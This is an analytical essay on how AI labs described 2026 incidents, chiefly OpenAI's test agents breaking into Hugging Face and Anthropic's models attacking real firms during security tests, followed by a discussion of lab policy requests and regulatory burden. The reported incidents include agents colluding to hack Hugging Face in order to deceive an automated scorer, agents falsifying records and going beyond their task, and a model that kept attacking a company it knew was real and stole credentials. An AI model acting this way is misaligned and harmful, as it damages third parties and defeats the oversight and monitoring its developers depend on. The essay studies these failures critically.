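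OpenAI's July statement said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true but misleading, because a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught its own models during the attack on Hugging Face. The alarm on 19 July concerned agents inside OpenAI's own systems, and it came six days after the attack had peaked and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. On 17 July, OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) sets out this sequence.

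### Which explanation predicts the July statement?

In its July statement, OpenAI described the models' capabilities in detail but said little about managers' failures. It described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and models that went to "extreme lengths", and said it was publishing early to help defenders and to show what models could now do.

The commercial explanation predicts this best, because a company would leave out the June alarm to avoid blame and emphasize its models' persistence to advertise them. Klonick's July reading of the statement was based on its tone. The August findings give that reading stronger support because they identify specific facts that OpenAI had but didn't use.

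Routine crisis communication would also explain much of OpenAI's statement. Lawyers tell companies not to admit fault in the first week, when the police are involved and the facts are uncertain, and OpenAI labelled its findings preliminary. Caution would explain the statement well if OpenAI had also said nothing about the models' abilities. But it told defenders about those abilities, and its stated reason for doing so applied at least as strongly to what it left out. Other labs were running similar tests that week, and a warning to check that their monitoring was switched on would have been more useful than anything else in the statement.

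Alarm could also lead a company to make such a statement, since frightened people talk about what frightened them. Engineers who had just watched their models break into another company may have found the monitoring less interesting. This would explain what the statement emphasizes better than why it leaves out early July.

The moat explanation fits less closely. It also predicts that a lab would hide its mistakes, but it adds that the lab would want readers to worry about other developers' models. The July post included a chart from Britain's AI Security Institute that compared open-weight models with frontier ones, but OpenAI drew no conclusion from it about open models. In August OpenAI came closer to such a warning, writing that many outside models, "including open-source ones", would soon have similar abilities. Schneier makes nearly the same claim, that plenty of models could have done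 this, but he concludes that restricting models is futile, so OpenAI's statement is weak evidence of a campaign for restrictions.

OpenAI was under pressure when it released the rest of its account, although many companies under as much pressure say nothing. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for it to say more. AEI, a Washington think tank, asked when the company had first learned that its test had broken out and why it took so long to notice. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted the details released for others to study. The next day OpenAI posted that the incident was "unprecedented" and "an important moment for AI safety", and that its review was continuing. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of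 the full account.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is an admission rather than an observation. Journalists mostly quoted the report's wording. Perhaps a lawyer edited only one of the documents, or perhaps nobody noticed the difference, but a reader could cite the blog post as proof that OpenAI had confessed, or the report as proof that it hadn't.

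### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, working with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other.

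In July, OpenAI had described models so fixated on a test that they stole the solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. The agents expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained improperly, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

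The agents also worked together on the attack. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the attempt. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the peak of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it, although their written reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified in small trials of the technique.

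A company trying to advertise dangerous models in July would have wanted to use these facts. OpenAI didn't use them, and the simplest explanation is that it hadn't found them yet. This evidence counts against the advertising theory unless OpenAI already knew the facts, and nothing suggests that it did. For the same reason, the July statement overstated OpenAI's care and understated the danger.

In August, OpenAI and the investigators still stressed different things. OpenAI's post named cheating "by looking up solutions online" as a primary driver, though it later explained the agents' concern with the scorer. It also gave several examples of agents that refused to take part or objected to particular tactics, and presented them as a sign that some ethical boundaries had held. Those refusals did happen, but the post didn't make clear how few agents on the board stayed out of the attack.

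The limits on the investigation matter as much as the findings:

- OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later break-in to its own systems.
- The quality of its safeguards, the extent of the damage, its own investigation and its planned repairs were all outside the agreed scope.
- It could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained.
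- The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

The investigators accepted no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were far too long to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They warned that the model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and might have misled them without their noticing.

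Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about the other pressure on them, so readers can take it into account more easily than in most corporate inquiries. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they write in a footnote that they worried about discouraging other labs from inviting investigators. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They also say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

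Outsiders have checked what the agents did, but only OpenAI has described in detail what its staff did, and the blame-shifting theory is about the staff's conduct. The admissions about May and June are fairly credible, because companies rarely invent embarrassing facts about themselves. The subpoenas may eventually show whether there are more such facts.

At OpenAI's request, one of the seven questions the investigators agreed to answer was whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. They concluded that it had. That answer suits OpenAI because it spreads the blame, but it seems to be correct. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks were the ones that usually looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that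 none of its models had ever solved. But OpenAI chose to run the test and to give some agents enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

### A containment failure, a capable model, or both

Many security specialists thought from the start that the main story was OpenAI's carelessness. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey called it "probably slightly reckless" to let an agent get that far. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought the company should have cut the test off from the rest of the world, though he said this kind of testing was normal. A specialist quoted by solomonh, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack*, was blunter about the claim that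 the model had escaped: "you failed to build the sandbox correctly, so of course it escaped".

The August account largely proved them right. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring system it was using by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and they suit the company because they suggest that the version customers use is much safer. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring after the incident, so the system available in early July might have done worse. Still, the figures make it very hard to argue that nobody could have contained the incident.

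Some critics denied that the models had done anything OpenAI hadn't asked for. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said the system had "followed specific instructions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Woodward said something similar. This claim hasn't held up. OpenAI's report doesn't include the exact prompt, an omission that Forlini criticised, but Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions restricted each agent to one specified weakness in its target and warned that other methods would fail. The findings support Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who told Scientific American in July that hacking another company was clearly on the list of unacceptable solutions. Cools did correctly point out that people had decided to switch off the safeguards.

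The critics also disagreed about how impressive the attack was. By late July, researchers had studied Hugging Face's record of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported their conclusion that the techniques were old and the agent extremely noisy. One of them, Kyle Ryan, called it "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". He was talking about Hugging Face, whose systems had spotted the attack but hadn't alerted a human forcefully enough. The agent's autonomy and endurance did impress him. A month later, it turned out that hundreds of agents had divided the work among themselves.

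The later evidence made OpenAI look more careless and its models more capable. Live Science and Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) had treated both problems as serious. People who argued about which one really explained the incident were mostly arguing about whom to blame. The distinction does matter for preventing future incidents, because a lab can fix a configuration in a week. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If they are right, OpenAI was justified in warning of a wider danger, even though a competent test team would probably have prevented this incident.

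### Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

We can't use the same table for Anthropic's most disputed claim about an AI attack, because there are almost no investigators' findings to compare it with.

Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on other organisations. It called the operation a "fundamental shift". According to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025), Anthropic counted about 30 targets, some of which the hackers breached, and said that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

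That percentage is the share of operations the software carried out, which doesn't show who supplied the skill. If a hacker makes ten decisions and software runs ninety commands as a result, the software has done 90% of the operations, even if all the skill was the hacker's. In this case, people had built the system that broke the attack into small pieces so that Claude wouldn't refuse them, and Claude then ran ordinary, freely available hacking tools. To judge how much AI helped, a reader would need to know how long the same people would have taken without it.

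Security professionals had a more basic complaint, which was that Anthropic didn't name the tools or publish any indicators of compromise. Companies that report an attack normally publish these indicators, such as the internet addresses or file fingerprints the attackers used, so that others can check their own networks. The Stack quotes one consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" and a researcher known as djnn, who pointed out that hardly any of the information could be verified. The Stack also found better examples from the month before. The security firm Volexity had published technical indicators for a suspected Chinese group that used AI, and OpenAI had matched attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of hacking methods.

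Others doubted the central claim. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that Dan Tentler, a security specialist, didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic had given sceptics some reason for doubt in 2024, when its security chief claimed that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. A researcher then showed that the model had apparently invented both the bug and the fix. LeCun drew on this wider distrust when he replied to Senator Murphy with an accusation about regulatory capture.

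Anthropic's answer to the technical complaint was thin. It said it had told affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so the people who most needed the details may have received them privately. The day after publishing its announcement, it also corrected an exaggeration. It had first written that the attackers' AI made thousands of requests per second, when the AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second. But the report acknowledged that Claude often overstated what it had found during the attack and sometimes made up data. An advertiser would probably have left that out, although it also reassures readers that fully automatic hacking hadn't arrived.

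Later events have supported Anthropic's forecast more than its evidence. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 showed that AI agents could carry out a long intrusion with no human directing them, and the victim had its own records, so it didn't depend on the developer's word. This weakens Tentler's doubt about what the models could do. djnn's complaint about the evidence still stands, because an attack by a newer model from a different company can't confirm what Claude did for somebody else ten months earlier. The misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026 has a much longer list of hacking groups, but it can't confirm the earlier account either, because it comes from the same source.

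The November report is best described as unverified. Critics sometimes treated it as false for that reason, and defenders now treat the Hugging Face incident as if it had confirmed the report.

### How far accuracy bears on motive

An accurate statement is poor evidence of a good motive, because a lab with any of these motives would prefer to tell the truth when the truth helps it. An inaccurate account is better evidence of motive, provided we can show that someone knew it was wrong. By that standard, the strongest evidence from the Hugging Face incident is OpenAI's silence in July about what had happened in its own test environment earlier that month. That silence makes blame avoidance considerably more likely than it seemed at the time. Schneier described the incident as a security failure that OpenAI "turned into a PR opportunity", which seems about right to me for the first two weeks,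 though he added that the implications were real.

We can learn much less from this evidence about whether the companies were trying to shape regulation. A misstatement would point specifically to moat-building if it made rivals' models look more dangerous, or made OpenAI's own look like the safe alternative. None of the differences in the table does that clearly. OpenAI mostly flattered its own management, which is useful to almost any company, whatever its plans. Anthropic's unsupported figures don't point to one motive either. They could have come from a wish to alarm legislators, pride in a good investigation, or a threat-intelligence team that had never had to write for sceptical professionals before.

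OpenAI's crisis framing grew stronger as the facts came out, which the cynical theories also have trouble explaining. If the framing had depended on exaggeration, it should have faded. OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot" in its August document, where it admitted the most, but not in its July document, where it left the most out. The facts had become worse in the meantime, so a sincere company had more reason to be alarmed. A calculating company might have noticed that a larger danger makes its own mistakes look smaller, but to make that case it would have had to disclose the May sightings and the June alarm to its critics.

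## See which incidents are called crises and what is then requested

A lab can describe each accident accurately and still mislead people by choosing which ones to present as crises. For example, it might call a rival's accident a threat to the world and its own a mix-up with a contractor. Both descriptions may be true, but the difference between them may still be evidence of motive. The second check therefore compares the labs' statements to see which events they called crises, which they described calmly, and what they asked governments for afterwards.

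### A coding sheet

Researchers who compare texts usually fix their questions in advance and answer all of them for every text, which makes it harder to pick only the quotations that suit them. Six questions are enough for a statement about an AI incident:

- What are the strongest words the writer uses about the event? (Copy them out, because a summary will add the reader's own alarm or scepticism.)
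- Does the writer mainly blame the model, the company or somebody else?
- Does the writer mention rivals, by name or as a group?
- What does the writer ask a government to do? Advice to other labs and invitations to customers don't count.
- Whom would the requested rule bind?
- How many days have passed since the incident?

Four statements from 2026 show how this works. Two are OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face incident. Between those two, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's own models had broken into real organisations during tests. The last is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay Amodei published under his own name.

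| | OpenAI, 21 July | Anthropic, 30 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Amodei, 12 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest words | "unprecedented cyber incident" | "harness and operational failure" | "warning shot"; "real loss of control" | "catastrophic damage"; "taking over the entire internet" |
| Main cause | The models, with some safeguards off | A misconfigured test | The models and the company's safeguards | The agents; he rejects blaming one company |
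| Rivals | No lab named; open-weight models appear in a chart | OpenAI, as a contrast | "external models, including open-source ones" | OpenAI, as the main example |
| Policy request | None | None | None | Compulsory outside evaluators; permission for labs to coordinate; international agreements |
| Who would be bound | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Frontier companies, including Anthropic |
| Days since the incident | 8 | 6 since Anthropic found the incidents; about three months or more since the earliest | 44 | 61, or 53 since OpenAI's disclosure |

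None of the three incident reports contains a policy request. In July OpenAI invited security teams to apply for access to its models, and Anthropic encouraged other labs to search their own records. In August OpenAI wrote that the risks would need "the attention of the whole industry", which a reader who interprets requests broadly might count as a hint to legislators.

Only Amodei asked governments for anything, and he based much of his case on a competitor's accident. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that accident, the Hugging Face incident, to which he devoted a long paragraph. He gave Anthropic's own incidents part of a sentence, calling them "similar, though less severe".

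That emphasis was convenient for Anthropic, but the Hugging Face attack was also by far the largest known case, so anyone warning about AI agents that month would have started with it. Whether Amodei was too lenient with his own company depends on what its models had done.

### What Anthropic's models did

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. All happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other.

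In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money for the number, then found an email provider that didn't ask for one. Over about an hour, 15 real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that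 it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, noting that Claude had used access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. It also expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and more alignment work could overcome the risk. The operational label fits the research model fairly well. It fits Opus 4.7 badly, because that model kept attacking a company it had identified as real, and a firewall wouldn't fix that fault. Anthropic reported this itself, and the two victims it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, so it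 could probably have disclosed less.

Meta had a very similar accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that a Meta model broke into a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and that Meta said Irregular had wrongly left the internet connection open. Anthropic and Meta disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both attributed their accidents to a contractor's mistake. The routine crisis communication explanation predicts this response whatever a company believes about AI's dangers.

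Anthropic's emphasis then changed. In July it wrote that its incidents and OpenAI's were "otherwise quite different". In September Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss OpenAI's incident as one company's failure, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. These claims are compatible, but Anthropic first distanced itself from an embarrassed rival and then, when it wanted rules for the whole industry, put itself in the same position as that rival.

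One innocent explanation for the change is that Amodei had learned the incident was stranger than it had looked in July. METR and Redwood Research had since published their findings, and his description of a "fanatically devoted collective" of agents links to METR's account. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident of its own by then.

### The requests that came before the incident

Both companies had asked for federal rules before the public knew of any of these break-ins. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered an essay by Amodei, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out an accompanying framework. The company wrote that requiring labs to publish their safety practices was no longer enough, and that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal. OpenAI called for a "durable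 federal framework" the same month. On 15 July, six days before the disclosure, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was still making that case in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), which described the states' new laws as steps towards a national standard.

These dates show that the labs had their demands before the accident, but they could still have used the accident to revive them. Jack Clark had recommended something like that in 2025, when he told people to have policies ready for a crisis.

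If OpenAI planned to use the Hugging Face incident to shape regulation, it was slow to do so. Altman visited Congress in late July, about a week after the news broke. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reproduces notes by a reporter, Diego Areas Munhoz, who asked whether the incident had come up and was told "Not really." Altman said he was open to compulsory testing of models before release but wasn't there to discuss specific bills. He also seems to have said that OpenAI had a part in the "language" of the employees' letter about pacing AI. The notes are too brief to show what he meant, but they make the rumour that the company was involved in the letter more plausible.

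The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by mid-August, Representative Greg Casar was calling the incidents "an emergency" and wanted both chief executives to testify, and that 15 Republican attorneys general had told OpenAI it might have broken the law. By the time OpenAI pressed for federal legislation again, officials had been demanding action for weeks.

### September 2026

On Thursday 3 September, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

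Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the following Tuesday, 8 September, after three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but he did not call it fake.

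Coxon anticipated the commercial explanation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that people at the labs really believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. If he is right, the labs' public statements understate what their leaders believe, which is the reverse of what most critics allege.

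He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no reason to be "juicing up" its valuation. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about the executives he described. Two of his former colleagues supported him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

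On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI made its largest policy request of the year. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, and endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed. He wanted the federal rules to apply to a "handful" of well-funded labs, not to start-ups.

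The "policy window" in the title is a term from political science. John Kingdon used it in 1984 for a short period when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood coincide, so that advocates can get a proposal through. Lehane knew that such windows close and said he intended to use this one. He cited Astra's abilities, signs that AI was speeding up research, and Pachocki's essay, but not the Hugging Face incident, which was OpenAI's most obvious means of opening the window. The press connected the incident to the request. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the request came "after some of its own AI agents went rogue".

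Lehane's proposal that companies promptly notify victims in writing when a model under development gets past another organisation's security does resemble a lesson from July. But OpenAI didn't name its own accident when it asked for rules. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive made the case for rules mainly by describing that accident. Both choices would make sense if the companies wanted to avoid blame.

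### Amodei's three steps, and the replies

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei made three proposals. Frontier labs would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this at once and wanted governments to require it of the other labs. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that he ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, through shared testing before release, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

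He also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023. When others proposed a pause that year, he thought the extra time would be of no use, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about how stronger ones might misbehave. By 2026, models could deceive and hack well enough to be worth studying.

AFP's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) says that Coxon's post prompted the essay. The post may have determined when the essay was published, but four days is a short time to design a scheme that gives outsiders desks, badges and the right to publish. AFP also reports that Anthropic had called in June for slowing or suspending development.

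The request for coordination is hard to classify. Competitors who agree to limit output usually break antitrust law, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks much the same. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the European Union could not have granted such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

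A waiver binds nobody, so it isn't a regulatory moat. It could still be regulatory capture if the labs used it to compete less and this harmed customers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", but also proposes a way to structure safety talks among the labs. The accusation that Amodei is building a moat needs different evidence from the accusation that he is forming a cartel.

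Altman replied the same day, agreeing on the need to "pace the frontier" and saying OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. According to ABC News, he also said his company needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. That statement would have worked against any joint campaign by the two labs for the exemption. Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, wrote only "Dario is right".

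Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed on 15 September. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the Guardian's report that he told companies to "run as fast as you can", and to hold a product back until they know it is safe instead of begging the government to step in. His criticism is fair to any lab that asks for a law before acting itself. But a lab that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, a problem Amodei's proposal for coordination was meant to solve.

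President Trump had already rejected the idea. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the next day he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

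Amodei can't have been very surprised, since Trump had also dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, two days before the essay appeared. That made it a bad time to publish the essay if the aim was to frighten the White House into quick action. The timing would have made more sense if the intended audience was voters or the Congress they were about to elect.

### The November principles

Amodei made a more specific request in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier AI with five elements:

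- requirements for companies to assess the risks of their models
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people
- pacing of frontier development more generally

Two months earlier he had mostly wanted the government to let labs coordinate and to require them to let evaluators in. Now he wanted it to regulate how fast they could go. He didn't want a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

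Amodei introduced the principles by arguing, without relying on any incident, that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build and govern it. This is consistent with a long-held belief, but also with a campaigner needing a new argument because his crisis was four months old. Amodei could also now cite a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that, he wrote, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so Trump's dismissal in September had not been the administration's final position.

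The essay appeared in the month that Anthropic's shares began trading. General praise of regulation might have satisfied investors, but the essay went well beyond that by proposing to limit the speed of the company's own research. Its five headings would still need much more work to become a bill.

### When the labs sounded calm

December 2026 may have been the labs' best opportunity to raise alarm, because their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which protects payments, messages and government secrets. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said there was no immediate threat to the public. On the coding sheet, the statement would score low for severity, and the entry for policy requests would be blank.

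The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

A supporter of the moat explanation could point out that the labs sounded alarmed in September, when they wanted a say in new rules, but calm in December, when alarm might have led the government to restrict their research. Amodei had also spent the autumn asking the government to help slow AI down, which makes the contrast sharper.

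However, there are good reasons to be calm about an unpublished flaw in cryptography. Nobody had been harmed, frightening people would not fix the flaw, and details would help attackers. Markets were already nervous, and the administration also wanted reassurance. Not announcing a pause is also different from refusing one, since the companies may have accepted some of the agency's terms in private. Still, the statement is strong evidence against the crude theory that labs exaggerate every danger they find.

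### What each explanation predicts, and why four statements can't decide

Amodei's essay combines strong language with a policy request, as the moat explanation predicts. But he singled out OpenAI, which is as well placed as Anthropic to comply with expensive rules, rather than a small developer or a maker of open-weight models. OpenAI's Lehane wrote that safety rules shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". The company could easily say this whatever its intentions, though critics can quote it if OpenAI later supports using safety rules to restrict open models.

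The ordinary-reaction explanation predicts that companies will describe more harmful incidents as more severe, and will make much the same requests before and after an incident. Their descriptions did roughly match the harm. The Hugging Face attack was bigger than Anthropic's incidents, and the cryptography findings had hurt nobody. The requests for federal rules and Anthropic's call for a slowdown, both made in June, continued into the autumn, although OpenAI now endorsed some state bills it hadn't supported before. Anthropic's change of emphasis between July and September fits this explanation less well.

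OpenAI's warnings in early September came within days of a major launch, as the commercial explanation predicts. Lehane cited the new model's abilities as a reason for legislation, and in doing so advertised them. Anthropic's July disclosure also fits the commercial explanation, because the company described its own faults as mainly technical.

So each explanation can claim some of the evidence, as one would expect with so few statements. Suppose somebody filled in the coding sheet for four statements by tossing a coin for every answer. The chance that one particular question would line up perfectly with severity, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. With five questions to compare, the chance that at least one would line up is

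1 − (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.49.

A reader who looks for a pattern in a table this small will therefore find a perfect one about half the time by chance alone.

The statements also differ for reasons unrelated to motive. Three are incident reports, which security staff and lawyers help to write, and one is a chief executive's essay, which usually has more adjectives and more advice for governments. Lehane's policy post is a fairer match for Amodei's essay than either of OpenAI's incident reports, and using it in the table would have made the two companies look more alike.

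People remember the statements that frightened them and forget the calm ones, which also biases the selection of examples. Critics choose their examples too. According to Slashdot, LeCun brought up GPT-2 when Amodei called for a slowdown. Of the old alarms, that one looks worst in hindsight. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more careful about the July disclosures, writing that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

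A proper study would start from a list of incidents compiled by neither the labs nor their critics, and record what each developer said about each one, or that it said nothing. The OECD's incident monitor could be a starting point, but some entries would have to be removed. One of them, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), covers Coxon's departure, and a resignation isn't the kind of incident the study needs. The list should also include incidents that someone other than the developer revealed. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that an Anthropic model it was testing had created online profiles to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code.

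The larger problem is sample size. If labs called 60% of their rivals' incidents crises but only 30% of their own, a study would need about 40 incidents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The frontier labs probably haven't had that many public incidents, so researchers would have to include near misses and worrying test results, or wait for more incidents.

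No published study seems to have coded the labs' incident statements in this way. The discourse analysis by De, Lima and Zou examined general safety documents and didn't compare the incidents that companies publicised with those they played down. In such a study, at least two people should code each statement separately, from copies with the company names removed, because a coder who already distrusts Anthropic is likely to find the same sentence more manipulative when it is attributed to Anthropic than to Meta.

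## Work out who would pay: the rules requested and the companies' own sacrifices

A lab can ask for regulation in public-spirited language when most of the cost would fall on others. An outsider can't tell this from the wording, but can often find out by estimating what each requested rule would cost the lab and its competitors. A similar estimate helps in judging the labs' own sacrifices, because a company that gives up something it hardly values hasn't shown that it means what it says.

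### Burden as a share of revenue

A rule's burden on a firm is the rule's yearly cost to that firm, C, divided by the firm's yearly revenue, R:

burden = C / R

Suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, run safety tests that cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million, which few firms could survive. A rule can therefore, without mentioning a large firm's smaller rivals, raise their costs far more relative to revenue than it raises the large firm's.

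Now suppose the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Invented firm | Yearly revenue | Burden without the exemption | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $50 million | 40% | 0% |
| Just above the line | $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Large | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption spares small firms these costs, so a critic who still says the law will crush start-ups has to explain how. But a firm just above the threshold still bears a burden about 39 times the large firm's. The exemption also gives growing firms a reason to stay small. A firm whose revenue rises from $495 million to $510 million gains $15 million in sales and takes on $20 million in costs. Legislators can soften this effect by adding duties gradually as firms grow. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would tier duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,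 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Costs that grow with revenue don't give large firms the same advantage. If regulators kept all of the large firm's products off the market for two weeks, it could lose about $770 million, nearly 40 times the cost of its tests. The small firm would lose the same share of its revenue, about 3.8%. A large lab that asks for paperwork rules can bear them more easily than its smaller rivals can, but if it asks the government to take the power to block releases, it accepts a risk that grows with its own sales.

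The formula works badly for makers of open-weight models. A rule may require something they can't do however much they spend, such as withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded. Their revenue also doesn't reliably show what they can afford, since some earn almost nothing from models they give away and others belong to very rich companies.

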